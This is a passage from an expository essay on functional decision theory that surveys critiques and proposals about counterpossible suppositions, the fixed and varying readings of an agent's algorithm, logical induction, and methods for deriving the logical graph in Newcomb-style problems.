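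Joyce put some limits on supposition. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* credits him with unifying EDT and CDT, and describes a family of theories that includes both. In every member of the family, supposing a proposition A turns the agent's beliefs P into new beliefs P_A, which must form a probability function and make A certain (P_A(A) = 1). Schwarz argues that FDT breaks both conditions.

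The calculation with E and H shows how it breaks the first. For the second, Schwarz gives the example of blackmail. An agent who supposes that FDT recommends refusing to pay should conclude that she probably won't receive a threat, in which case she won't refuse anything. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem works the same way. If Fiona's function yields "two boxes" when she sees that box B is full, there is a 99% chance that she will find it empty, so the act she is evaluating, taking both boxes when both are full, has a probability of 1%.

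A defender could repair this by treating the function's outputs, rather than the acts, as the options. Supposing that the function yields "refuse" does make it certain that the function yields "refuse". But any ordinary probability function gives a mathematical impossibility a probability of 0, so none can make a false output certain. With this repair, the two conditions contradict each other whenever Fiona considers an output that her function does not have.

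Schwarz seems to be right that Joyce's theorem does not carry over to FDT as it stands. He considers such theorems optional, however, and would have had little objection if Yudkowsky and Soares had not claimed to have one. FDT could drop the theorem but would still need probabilities.

### The agent's "not" and the theorist's "not"

At the 24th Amsterdam Colloquium in 2024, Kocurek offered a way to keep probabilities under impossible suppositions. He thinks that most human agents can avoid such suppositions, but that an artificial agent with access to its own source code may need them.

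His example is an agent who supposes a plain contradiction, "A and not-A", and so gives it a probability of 1. A conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, so A and not-A must each have a probability of 1. But the probability of not-A is 1 minus the probability of A, so it must also be 0.

Kocurek replies that this argument rests on a confusion between two uses of "not" and "and". A theorist who states the laws of probability uses these words in their classical sense, in which not-A is true exactly when A isn't. The agent may use them differently in her own thinking. For example, an intuitionistic logician doesn't accept that every statement is either true or false, so she may be less than certain of "A or not-A". A theorist can still use classical logic when describing this logician's beliefs.

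Kocurek therefore writes the agent's "not" and "and" as ¬ and ∧, and the theorist's as − and ∩. In the simplest case, where only the agent's "not" behaves unusually, her beliefs under the supposition are as follows.

| Statement | Probability |
|---|---|
| A | 1 |
| ¬A (the agent's "not") | 1 |
| A ∧ ¬A (the agent's contradiction) | 1 |
| −A (the theorist's "not") | 0 |
| A ∩ −A (the theorist's contradiction) | 0 |

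The laws of probability require the probabilities of A and ¬A to add up to 1. The theorist treats ¬A as just another sentence that the agent can believe or disbelieve.

Fiona's arithmetic can be treated the same way. In her language, E rules out H, but a theorist can still describe scenarios in which she counts both as true and distribute probabilities over those scenarios in the ordinary way. As long as statements about boxes and money behave normally, the probabilities that box B is full and that it is empty add up to 1, and she can calculate her expected utilities.

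This answers the objection that no such probabilities exist, but it barely constrains them. When Fiona supposes that her function yields "two boxes", she could coherently give box B a 1% or a 99% chance of being full, and Kocurek's distinction gives her no reason to prefer either figure. She would reject two-boxing at 1% but might well accept it at 99%.

### Probabilities for unproved sentences

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* repeated the worry about coherence, and Demski answered by appealing to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

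Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical facts. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is, since any statement implies a mathematical truth. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain that the digit is a 7, even if she has never calculated it.

Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that gives every sentence of a formal language a probability and revises them as a slower process produces proofs. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader who uses an efficiently computable strategy and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits. If there is no quick way to predict the digits of π, the algorithm learns to assign about 10% probability to the claim that a given distant digit is a 7. Its probabilities become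 fully consistent with logic only in the limit of infinitely many steps.

Demski considered this substantial progress towards answering the objection. An agent can have orderly beliefs about mathematics without being certain of everything that follows from what she knows. While deliberating, she can be unsure what her own function outputs, and can calculate the probability that box B is empty given that the function outputs "two boxes".

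Suppose she assigns a 2% probability to her function yielding "two boxes", and a 1.98% probability to it yielding "two boxes" while box B is empty. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a 99% chance that the box is empty if her function yields "two boxes". But as she becomes surer that she will take one box, the result depends on ever smaller numbers. If the two figures are 0.01% and 0.0099%, the answer is still 99%, but lowering the second figure by only 0.005 percentage points reduces it to 49%. Once she has proved that her function yields "one box", both figures are 0 and the conditional probability is undefined.

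Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Before a proof of Fermat's last theorem is found, their algorithm has to treat the theorem's falsehood as a real possibility, and if the proof takes a long time, the probabilities it assigns conditional on that falsehood are probably reasonable. In the limit, however, it gives the falsehood a probability of 0, and they have no guarantee that the conditional probabilities are reasonable. They list the treatment of counterpossibles as an open problem.

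An agent might try to choose before she proves what she will choose. That would avoid dividing by 0, but she would still be treating her output as evidence. Demski himself said that logical induction had so far produced only an evidential kind of conditional, which agrees with FDT in some problems but not in general. Logical induction therefore helps with uncertainty about a sentence, but provides no rule for supposing the sentence false once the agent knows that it is true. (Whether it could help an agent learn the arrows of a logical graph is a separate matter.)

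### What stays fixed

People are fairly good at supposing that a particular event had gone differently. For example, if somebody had struck a match at noon, the room would have been brighter just afterwards, and the morning would have been the same. But a statement about what a function yields on an input is not about any time or place. Schwarz observed that there are no good models for supposing such general statements, even when the statements could be true.

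He gave an abstract example in which FDT actually yields B in one decision problem and B′ in another. If an agent supposes that FDT yields A in the first problem, should she assume that it still yields B′ in the second? If not, FDT may sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

Suppose A pays the agent $10 more than B today, and B′ will pay her $1,000 more than A′ tomorrow. If she holds tomorrow's output fixed, she should choose A. If she thinks A today comes with A′ tomorrow, and B with B′, then B looks $990 better, although it is the worse choice today and nothing she does today affects tomorrow's options.

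In their graph for the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky and Soares use separate nodes for what Fiona would do on seeing box B full and on seeing it empty, and they hold one output fixed while varying the other. This seems sensible, but it is hard to justify from how the function works. In the original problem, Fiona's function calculates that one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, then returns the option with the larger total. For it to return "two boxes" instead, some part of this process would have to be different.

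Perhaps the last step would return the option with the smaller total, in which case she would also choose badly in every other problem. Perhaps 0.99 × 1,000,000 would not be 990,000, which would affect every calculator that multiplied those numbers. Or perhaps the function would have an exception for this one input. This would leave her other decisions unchanged, as Yudkowsky and Soares want, and a predictor who simulated her step by step would encounter the exception too. But a predictor who relied on the general rule that Fiona chooses the larger total would not know about the exception, so he would still fill box B, and two-boxing would pay $1,001,000.

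Simple addition has the same problem, as *Contaminated Worlds Theory* illustrates with several readings of "6288 + 1048 ≠ 7336". If the statement is taken literally, subtracting 1048 from both sides gives 6288 ≠ 6288. If addition has an exception only for these two numbers in this order, 6289 + 1047 and 1048 + 6288 can still equal 7336, so a calculator that adds the numbers in the opposite order need not change. Or the right-hand side could be in base 16, where the correct sum is 1CA8, and the statement would be true without any change in arithmetic.

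MacAskill thought the changes would be much more drastic. He argued that because the laws of nature rely on mathematics, in the nearest world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, either mathematics is radically different or every mathematical statement is true. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* he imagined such a world as having no atoms or electrons, and therefore nothing of value. If supposing a different output took Fiona to a world like that, she would be comparing $1,000,000 with a world with nothing of value, and the contents of the boxes would be irrelevant.

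Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a hypothetical is only scratch work and may leave out a great deal. Fiona's graph for Newcomb's problem has no node for electrons, so her hypothetical can't remove them. This is a fair reply to the idea that she must imagine a universe without matter. But the electrons remain only because somebody decided that they do not depend on her function, and MacAskill asked what justifies that decision.

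### Three ways to choose the scenario

Kocurek sorts philosophers' many accounts of counterpossibles into three families. One family ranks worlds by their similarity to ours, as the usual theory does, but adds impossible worlds. *Impossible Worlds* (Jago 2015) describes these worlds as representations of impossible things and happenings. A representation can include one false sum without including everything that follows from it. A defender of FDT can use this to answer MacAskill, because a world with one mathematical error and the usual atoms is surely more like ours than a world with no atoms.

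A ranking of worlds by similarity would then replace the logical graph. In Newcomb's problem, Fiona would have to use it to compare two impossible worlds in which her function yields "two boxes". In the first, the predictor's model of her also yields "two boxes", and box B is empty. In the second, the model still yields "one box", and box B is full, as it very probably is in reality. The first world preserves the agreement between Fiona and the model, while the second preserves the prediction and the contents of the box. She should take one box if the first is more similar to the actual world, and both if the second is. Keeping the error as small as possible preserves the atoms, but it may also favour the second world, removing the dependence that FDT needs.

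A second family of accounts extends causal models with nodes for facts that could not have been otherwise. Kocurek calls these grounding accounts, because one fact grounds another when the second holds in virtue of the first. Equation (4) already has this form, so FDT would still use the graph. Like FDT, these philosophical accounts intervene on mathematical facts, but someone still has to judge which facts ground which, even when the facts imply each other, as 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 − 3 = 2 do.

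Kocurek favours accounts in which the meanings of words change. For example, if a foot had eleven inches, a woman of 5 feet 8 inches would be over six feet tall. Her height would be the same, but the word "foot" would mean something else. Earlier accounts already allowed conditionals to change the meanings of ordinary words. Kocurek and Jerzak, in *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, extend the idea to logical words such as "not". To assess a counterpossible, an agent considers pairs of an interpretation of her words and a world, and checks whether the "then" part is true in pairs that make the "if" part true. She doesn't need impossible worlds, although for simple conditionals the resulting logic is the same as if she used them.

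Many pairs of a world and an interpretation make "my function yields 'two boxes'" true. Fiona could keep the actual world and swap the meanings of "one" and "two", and box B would still be full. She could also let "my function" refer to a different function and choose a world where she and the predictor's model both compute it. Box B would then be empty. FDT needs pairs of the second kind. Kocurek says agents consider only a small set of reasonable interpretations, and context determines which are reasonable. This set would serve the same purpose as the logical graph, and he acknowledges that he has no complete theory of how to select it.

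Kocurek also doubts that any single similarity ranking or graph would suit every case. He suggests developing them for particular applications, perhaps by having artificial agents learn which ones earn the most in a range of typical scenarios. An agent trained on Newcomb's problem would presumably come to use a graph with an arrow to the prediction, since using it would earn her more. This would give her a reason to use that graph with similar predictors, but not a way to work out which arrows to draw for unfamiliar kinds of predictor. Kocurek grants that an account of how agents should assess the probability of a counterpossible would be more satisfactory.

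## Replacing the impossible supposition with an ordinary one

An agent doesn't need a theory of impossible suppositions if she can make ordinary ones instead. Schwarz asked why Yudkowsky and Soares have her suppose that a mathematical function returns something it doesn't, when she could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". Some possible agents do choose A, so this is an ordinary supposition. Those agents may not follow FDT, but Schwarz didn't see why that should matter. It seemed to him that Yudkowsky and Soares assume an FDT agent is certain that she follows FDT, and stays certain whatever she supposes. He guessed that they had a reason, but they don't give one.

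Schwarz also pointed out that FDT closely resembles two earlier proposals, one by the philosopher David Gauthier and one in Justin Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*. Both assess an agent's dispositions to choose, which could have been different without any change in mathematics.

### Two readings of "my algorithm"

Kocurek makes the suggestion precise by separating two readings of the phrase "the agent's decision algorithm". "The number of planets" has the same ambiguity. The solar system has eight planets, so "if the number of planets were seven" normally means "if there were one planet fewer". But someone could also use "the number of planets" as a name for eight, and would then be supposing that eight is seven.

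On the fixed reading, "my algorithm" names the function the agent actually runs, and keeps naming that function whatever she supposes. On the varying reading, it refers in each possible world to whichever function she runs there. If her function recommends one box, the supposition "my algorithm recommends two boxes" is impossible on the fixed reading, but on the varying reading it is true in any world where she runs an algorithm that recommends two boxes.

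Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly choose the fixed reading. Their agent asks what would happen if her actual decision process reached a different conclusion, not what would happen if she used a different process.

Kocurek writes δ for the function that the agent actually runs and δ̂ for whichever function she runs in a given world. If Δ is her decision situation, δ(Δ, x) is the value that δ gives to an option x. To evaluate an option a, she supposes one of the following:

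fixed reading: argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a

varying reading: argmaxₓ δ̂(Δ, x) = a

Both formulas mean that the algorithm gives a the highest value. The rest of the expected utility calculation is the same on either reading.

### When the readings coincide

The two readings lead to the same choices if the agent satisfies a condition that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. With P(A ‖ B) for the probability of A on the supposition that B, the condition is

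P(δ̂ = δ ‖ argmaxₓ δ̂(Δ, x) = a) = P(δ̂ = δ ‖ argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a) = 1.

In words, whichever way she supposes that her algorithm recommends a, she remains certain that she would be running the function she actually runs.

On the varying reading, she supposes that the algorithm she runs recommends a. By the condition, she is then certain that this algorithm is δ, so she is certain that δ recommends a, which is what she supposes on the fixed reading. The same reasoning works in the other direction. Because each supposition makes the other certain, Kocurek assumes that they give every other statement the same probability, which makes the expected utilities equal.

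Counterfactual Robustness is a strong condition. In many possible worlds, the agent runs a different algorithm that recommends a, but the condition requires her to ignore all of these and consider an impossible world where δ itself has a different output. Kocurek notes that this violates the philosopher Daniel Nolan's principle that any possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one.

Kocurek thinks people rarely satisfy the condition, because they can't observe their own decision-making well enough to know which algorithm they run. He allows for exceptions, such as someone who has learned her algorithm through years of therapy or brain scans, and a decision theorist so convinced of a theory that she is certain she would use it whatever it recommended. The condition may be more reasonable for artificial agents with access to their own source code, which were the original motivation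 for FDT.

But an agent can know her algorithm without satisfying the condition. Someone who knows that she took the bus this morning can still suppose that she walked. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, an essay on LessWrong, applies this to a robot that reads its source code, finds that it is program A, and then takes action X. According to the essay, if the robot had taken action Y instead, its code would have been a different program, B, and it would have read B. This scenario contains no contradiction.

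In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris_Leong (2019) recommends that the agent set aside some of what it knows about itself. Suppose a program can take $5 or $10 and knows that it always maximizes its winnings. It can infer that it will take the $10, so taking the $5 is inconsistent with what it knows. If it forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p, it can compare the possible values of p without contradiction.

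So even an artificial agent that has read its code can use the varying reading. It then has to decide what else would be different if it ran another program. A commenter on *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* imagined a program that has repeatedly chosen between going left for $10 and going right for $5. A world where its programming makes it go right, despite all that experience, might differ from ours in other ways, including what going right pays. Suppose, for example, the program thinks that going right would pay $100 in 10% of such worlds and $5 in the rest. Going right then seems to pay $14.50 on average, so the program goes right and gets $5 instead of $10. The essay's author replied that it would be even stranger to suppose that a program that maximizes its winnings goes right while still maximizing them, but agreed that the approach was not yet worked out.

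A causal decision theorist can avoid the commenter's problem by changing the program and holding the payoffs fixed, since the program doesn't cause them. The varying reading therefore works best when causal relations already determine what should change.

### What the predictor predicts

Yudkowsky and Soares considered and rejected a theory they call FDT′, which is much like the varying reading. An agent who follows FDT′ has a set of alternative decision functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. She works out how well she would do if she ran each of them instead of her actual function d, and then imitates the best. The function d carries out this search and is not in the set.

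Yudkowsky and Soares object that the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the output of d. If the agent imagines running f₁ while the predictor still models d, the prediction no longer matches her choice. To make them match, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts d does so as if d behaved like f₁. She then needs to know what they would predict if d had an output it doesn't have, which is the impossible supposition that FDT′ was meant to avoid.

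But "the predictor predicts the agent's function" also has a fixed and a varying reading. Suppose that the predictor scans the agent's brain and works out what she will do. If the agent had been running f₁ at the time of the scan, the predictor would have found f₁ and predicted its output. The predictor would have made no prediction about d, so we don't need to imagine d behaving differently. For the same reason, Kocurek describes the algorithm's output as in effect a common cause of the choice and the prediction. The agent can calculate the usual expected payoffs of $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two without supposing anything impossible.

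The objection therefore fails against Kocurek's version when the agent's disposition causes the prediction. The agent only has to suppose that she already had the different algorithm when the predictor examined her. If she supposes instead that she acquired it afterwards, the contents of box B stay the same, and she takes both boxes.

For predictors like this, the varying reading also provides a way to test the arrow, which FDT otherwise lacks. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, an experimenter could randomly assign decision rules, instead of actions, to a group of agents. If she does this before the predictor examines them, she can record how often box B is full for agents with each rule, without having to change a mathematical fact.

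The objection is stronger when the predictor never examines the agent. Suppose the agent is a program, and the predictor tested the manufacturer's master copy before anyone installed it on the agent's machine. The prediction would have been different if the manufacturer had written a different program, but not if someone had merely installed a different program on this one machine. "If the algorithm I run recommended two boxes" could describe either situation, so the agent still needs to know which one to imagine.

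### How far back the difference goes

Ordinary twins raise the same question. MacDermott and colleagues treat them as two agents with the same source code, which a computer compiles into a running program once for each twin. Changing the result of one agent's compilation does not affect her twin. If she takes the varying reading to mean this change, she should defect. If she instead traces the difference back to the shared source code, her twin would also be different, and she should cooperate.

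Kocurek says that the varying reading is arguably enough to give the answers FDT's advocates want in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion problem and Death in Damascus. None of these problems involves a twin, and a comparison with Neal's version of the smoking problem shows that adding one causes trouble. In Neal's version, the lesion tends to make people use a decision rule that recommends smoking.

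The two problems have the same causal structure. Shared source code gives both twins their decision rules, just as the lesion influences the agent's decision rule and causes cancer. If the agent traces a difference in her rule back to its cause, she cooperates with her twin but also refrains from smoking. If she doesn't trace it back, she smokes but defects. FDT's advocates want her to cooperate and smoke, so she would have to trace the difference back only in the twin problem, and the causal graph gives her no reason to do that. FDT's usual reason for treating the problems differently is that the twin computes her function and the cancer does not, but the varying reading doesn't use that fact.

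*Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* similarly expects its approach to have a lot in common with EDT. In that approach, a different action means different code, which in turn means that the programmers did something different. The essay compares this to the smoking lesion problem.

### Procreation

Schwarz devised a case called Procreation to show what goes wrong when an agent supposes that FDT recommends something different, instead of supposing that she has a different disposition. An agent is deciding whether to have children. She knows that having them would make her miserable, but she would much rather be miserable than not exist. She also has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well have had none, and she would not exist. Schwarz concludes that FDT tells her to have children, which gives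 her a much worse life than CDT would.

Schwarz gives no figures, but suppose that a happy life without children is worth 100 to her, a miserable life with them 50, and never existing 0. Let q be the probability that her father would have remained childless if her function had recommended it. On the fixed reading, the values are

have children: 50

remain childless: (1 − q) × 100

She has children if q is above 50%. On the varying reading, she supposes that she runs a different algorithm. Her algorithm didn't cause her father's choice, so she exists either way. Remaining childless is worth 100, and she chooses it.

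Commenters on Schwarz's post doubted that the case is possible. One argued that the father faced a different choice, because his existence didn't depend on it in the same way. This matters on the fixed reading because equation (4) gives the father's choice a separate variable if his beliefs or observations were different. Another supposed that every ancestor had faced the same choice. The line must have started with someone who had no such reason to have children, so he would have had none, and none of his descendants would exist.

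Schwarz replied that he had said only that the agent has reason to believe her father faced the same choice, and that he never meant the links in the case to be certain. That seems enough to make the case possible. An early ancestor could have wrongly believed the same thing about his own father and had children because of it. Schwarz said he was willing to be corrected, but wanted to see FDT properly applied to the case instead of "hand-wavy remarks about entanglement". That would require a graph showing whether the father's choice depends on the same output as the agent's.

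*How counterfactual are logical counterfactuals* raises the same problem on a larger scale. When an agent considers defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, she might suppose that only her exact copies and anyone simulating her in detail would defect too. Or she might suppose that all agents who follow her decision theory would defect in such dilemmas. Early humans might then have defected against one another and died out, so nobody would be alive to play. On the varying reading, her ancestors would still have survived, because her algorithm has no effect on them.

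But limiting the difference to a single agent can also be a mistake. Another commenter on Schwarz's post described an aircraft with three identical autopilots that fly it by majority vote. If one autopilot treats the other two's commands as fixed, it will be outvoted whenever it disagrees with them. It then rates every command equally and has no basis for choosing the right one. The commenter thought that each autopilot should treat the others' commands as changing with its own, but should not do the same for past commands, whose effects the instruments have already recorded. Schwarz, who defends CDT, agreed that this has some intuitive appeal.

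### A twin with no shared history

In addition to their example of distant calculators, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species that independently develop and adopt the same decision theory. They do not turn this example into a decision problem, but it can become one if the agent has a twin from the other species. The twin runs the same function on the same inputs, and nothing in either one's history has influenced the other. The payoffs are those of the original twin dilemma.

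On the fixed reading, the twin's choice changes with the agent's because both are outputs of the same function. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000, so the agent cooperates.

On the varying reading, she supposes that she runs a different algorithm, and the twin keeps his. His choice then stays the same whichever option she considers, so she defects for the extra $1,000, as a causal decision theorist would. Her twin reasons in the same way, so each gets $1,000. Tracing the difference back to its cause doesn't help, since there is no programmer or source code that they share. (If she satisfies Counterfactual Robustness, the two readings coincide and she cooperates, but then she is back to supposing that δ has an output it doesn't have.)

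An agent can keep the ordinary supposition and still cooperate by treating it as evidence. If she is unsure which algorithm she runs, learning that it recommends cooperation would make her expect her twin to cooperate too. Updateless EDT works this way, and MacDermott and colleagues consider it probably an adequate substitute for FDT. To them, it seems to disagree with FDT only in problems that philosophers consider questionably well defined, such as the smoking lesion. But in Neal's version, which doesn't require the agent to be unsure of her own desires, she would still refrain from smoking. And an agent who is certain which algorithm she runs, and what it recommends, would again have to condition on something with a probability of 0.

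Chris_Leong proposes that the agent instead replace her function with a similar one that has the other output, and make the same replacement in every process that subjunctively depends on the original. A world where she and her distant twin both run the new function is possible, so she can compare $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperate. She no longer has to suppose something mathematically false, but she has to know which processes to include. In Newcomb's problem, she has to include the predictor's model of her, and in Procreation she has to decide whether to include her father. Leong describes the problem of logical counterfactuals as working out which processes subjunctively depend on which, and somebody has to do that before the agent can make the replacement.

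## Attempts to derive the graph

Several authors have tried to give the agent a method for finding out for herself what depends on her decision function. Newcomb's problem is a convenient test. Yudkowsky and Soares drew the arrow from Fiona's function to the prediction by hand. A working method should produce this arrow, or something equivalent, but not one from her function to a lesion.

### Two attempts from 2015

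Soares and Fallenstein described two methods for UDT in 2015. The first works much like equation (4), but also needs a rule for how a change in the node for the agent's algorithm spreads through the graph.

Take their opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. With an arrow from the agent's algorithm to the opponent's action, and another from a source of randomness, her expected scores are

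cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

and she cooperates. But somebody had to draw those arrows. In Newcomb's problem, likewise, the method uses an arrow to the prediction only if somebody has already put one there.

The second method needs no graph. It takes the source code of two programs: A(), which is the agent, and E(), which is her whole environment and computes how well she does. It also takes a list of her possible actions and a list of outcomes from best to worst. Starting with the best outcome, she looks for an action a for which she can prove, from standard axioms of arithmetic, the statement

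if A() returns a, then E() returns this outcome.

If no action has such a proof, she moves on to the next best outcome. She takes the first action for which she finds a proof.

Suppose Newcomb's predictor is infallible because she runs a copy of the agent's program. E() then runs A() once to decide whether to fill box B, and again to see which boxes the agent takes. The best outcome, $1,001,000, would require the two runs to differ, so the agent finds no proof that either action leads to it. The agent can prove that "one box" leads to the next best outcome, $1,000,000, and so takes one box. Nobody has to draw an arrow in a graph or tell the agent which part of E() is the copy. If the copy were written in another programming language, the proof would be longer but would still exist.

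If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, neither action provably leads to a particular outcome, and Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that the method has trouble with chance. This case can be fixed by having E() return the agent's average payoff, which is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. But whoever writes E() then has to decide how the predictor's errors relate to the agent's output, which is part of what the graph should represent. The method also requires a way to tell whether a proof exists, and no computer program can always do that. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best action, not provide a practical algorithm.

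A more serious problem is that in formal logic, a conditional with a false "if" part is true whatever follows. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and A() is a trivial program that always returns Low. Someone uses the method to find the best action for A(). Since A() provably does not return Med, there is a proof that if it returns Med, the outcome is worth 3. If the search tries Med before High, it selects Med, which would actually lead to an outcome worth 2.

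An agent who applies the method to her own program avoids this error. Suppose she could prove that she won't take some action. She could then prove that this action leads to the best outcome. Since she looks for proofs about the best outcome first, she would take this action or another that provably leads to that outcome. If the axioms are consistent, she can't take this action, because doing so would contradict the proof that she won't. So either she gets the best outcome or she has no such proofs to mislead her. Soares and Fallenstein were still troubled that the method fails for other programs, and doubted that it captures what it means to ask what would happen.

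The proof search can also miss dependences that a person might want to include. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote; otherwise, neither gets anything. The human has heard that UDT is a powerful predictor, so he writes 9 and expects the agent to settle for 1. The agent simulates him, proves that writing 1 earns her $1 and that anything higher earns nothing, and writes 1. He chose 9 because he expected the agent to settle for 1, so one could argue that he would have chosen a lower number if UDT agents refused small shares. But the agent can compute his number without considering her own output, so the search treats the 9 as fixed.

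### Testing a graph against the agent's beliefs

*Operationalizing FDT*, a 2026 essay, returns to graphs and uses a method that statisticians use to find ordinary causal graphs. The method relies on conditional independence. Two variables are independent given a third if, for someone who knows the third, learning one gives no further information about the other. Before Yudkowsky's inspector has multiplied 678 by 987, she can learn what the calculator on Neptune will show by looking at the one in Mongolia. Once she knows the product, looking at the Mongolian screen gives her no new information about the one on Neptune. A graph with arrows from the product to each screen implies both facts, while a graph with no connection between the screens wrongly implies that they were independent even before she knew the product.

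To build a logical graph, the agent first writes down an intuitive guess. She then works out which independences the guess implies, compares them with her own probabilities, and revises the graph until they match. Finally, she applies a version of the do operator to her function's output. (The essay's author considers four versions.)

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who is still undecided expects the prediction to match her function's output. A graph that doesn't connect the two fails the test. A graph with an arrow from the function to the prediction passes, but so can a graph with that arrow reversed. In the reversed graph, setting the function's output cuts the arrow and leaves the prediction unchanged, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000. The test therefore may not settle the arrow's direction, which determines what she should do.

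*Operationalizing FDT* recognizes that several graphs can fit the same independences and gives two replies. The first is that the independences are the only part of causation worth caring about. This reply is incomplete, because the do operator gives different results in different graphs. The second is that real causal graphs contain many variables, so if one thing does not cause another, some dependence elsewhere in the graph will probably reveal it.

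The second reply is more promising, and the published Newcomb graph shows how it could work. That graph includes a node for whether the predictor is right, with an arrow to the prediction. Suppose the agent starts out 80% confident that her function yields "one box", and the predictor is wrong about 1% of one-boxers and 1% of two-boxers. The predictor's errors are then independent of the function's output but not of the prediction, because "two boxes" is the rarer prediction and a larger share of those predictions are mistakes. The published graph implies this pattern, but it would not if the arrow from the function's output to the prediction were reversed, so the test recovers that arrow and its direction.

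However, a predictor who is also right 99% of the time overall could have the opposite pattern. Suppose she predicts "one box" 80% of the time, and 1% of each kind of prediction is wrong.

| | Errors independent of the agent's output | Errors independent of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about one-boxers | 1% | 0.25% |
| Wrong about two-boxers | 1% | 3.9% |
| "One box" predictions that are wrong | 0.25% | 1% |
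| "Two boxes" predictions that are wrong | 3.9% | 1% |
| Arrow that fits | Function to prediction | Prediction to function |
| Resulting choice | One box | Both boxes |

It would be strange for Fiona to treat the pattern in the right-hand column as a reason to take both boxes, since one-boxers would still average about $997,000 against this predictor and two-boxers about $40,000. Including more variables might restore the arrow she wants. For example, if faults in the predictor's equipment affect the predictions but are unrelated to what agents' functions output, that is evidence for an arrow from the function to the prediction. The author's reply is therefore reasonable when the agent knows a lot about the predictor, but the usual description of Newcomb's problem doesn't include this information.

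The test also cannot easily distinguish the agent's function from her act. If her body always does what her function outputs, the two are perfectly correlated, and her beliefs are consistent with an arrow to the prediction from either one. To separate them, she has to consider cases where her hand slips and she takes the wrong box. If she thinks the prediction would match her function's output rather than her act, the arrow should start at the function.

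### Forgetting what one knows

An agent can only check for dependence among facts she is unsure about. Before the inspector does the multiplication, she is unsure what either screen will show but expects them to agree. Afterward, she is certain what each will show, so the probability she assigns to both results is 1 × 1, just as it would be if the screens were independent. Her beliefs no longer reflect the dependence, although the calculators haven't changed. Fiona has the same problem, because she is nearly certain that she will take one box.

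*Operationalizing FDT* therefore proposes that the agent "forget" the facts in question, for example by going back to her beliefs from before she knew them. A logical inductor, the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues designed to assign probabilities to unproved sentences, has a definite set of probabilities at every step. The agent could use the probabilities from a step before the inductor had settled what her function outputs.

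The agent has to forget the value of a fact without forgetting how it bears on other facts. If she goes back to a time before she studied the predictor's program, she will not know that it is a model of her, so her beliefs will give her no reason to draw the arrow. If she does not go back far enough, she will already know her function's output. There may be no point at which she knows that the program is a model of her but does not know her function's output. The author suggests that there might be crude ways to erase facts selectively in practice, but has no specific proposal.

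The other approach compares proofs and works even if the agent already knows the facts. It adapts an idea from information theory, where two strings of symbols share information if the shortest program that produces both is shorter than the two separate programs put together. Writing L(A) for the length of the shortest proof of A, two facts depend on each other if

L(A and B) < L(A) + L(B).

Suppose that proving what Fiona's function outputs takes 1,000 lines, and so does proving what the predictor's model outputs. If the predictor has copied Fiona's function, a proof of both might take only 1,050 lines, because most of the work is the same. If the two outputs were unrelated, it would take about 2,000. People often become confident of mathematical claims without a proof, so the author would extend the measure to less rigorous arguments.

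This would connect Fiona's function to a simulation of her and probably leave out a lesion. But the measure is symmetrical, so she would still need the independence test to find the direction of the arrow. Commenters also noticed that it cannot detect negative dependence, where one fact makes another less likely, because a proof of A never makes B harder to prove. Negative dependence can help determine the direction of arrows. For example, rain and a sprinkler can each wet a pavement, so if the pavement is wet, evidence of rain makes it less likely that the sprinkler was on. This pattern is a sign that the arrows run from the rain and the sprinkler to the pavement.

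Even a correct arrow would not be enough for equation (4). Shared proofs can connect the fact that Fiona's function yields "one box" to the fact that the predictor's model yields "one box". But she also needs to know what the model would have yielded if her function had yielded "two boxes". The statements that the function and the model yield "two boxes" are false, so there are no proofs of them to compare. Going back to earlier beliefs helps here, because an undecided agent has probabilities for the prediction given each output.

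The author has not checked whether shared proofs lead to intuitively correct graphs, and admits that a proper formalization would eliminate the initial guess. The procedure is meant to be closer to how the author would analyse a problem. But when several graphs pass the test, an agent has no reason to revise the one she guessed. If Fiona starts with an arrow from her function to the prediction, she can keep it and take one box. If her beliefs also fit the reversed arrow, a causal decision theorist who starts with the reversed arrow can keep it and take both boxes.

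### Choosing the source code

Stephen Casper proposed a simpler test in *Dissolving confusion around functional decision theory*, a reply to MacAskill's critique. Casper thinks decision theory is about which source code an agent should run. On this view, a prediction subjunctively depends on an agent to the extent that it relies on correlations that would hold whatever source code a designer chose for the agent.

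Applying the test requires knowing how the predictor works. One imagines giving the agent different code before she enters the problem, and asks whether the prediction would still tend to match her choice. Suppose that 99% of brown-eyed people take one box, 99% of blue-eyed people take both, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. Giving a brown-eyed agent code that takes both boxes would not change the prediction. The prediction therefore does not depend on her choice, and she should take both boxes. If the predictor instead reads the agent's code, changing the code would change the prediction as well, which gives the arrow in the published Newcomb graph.

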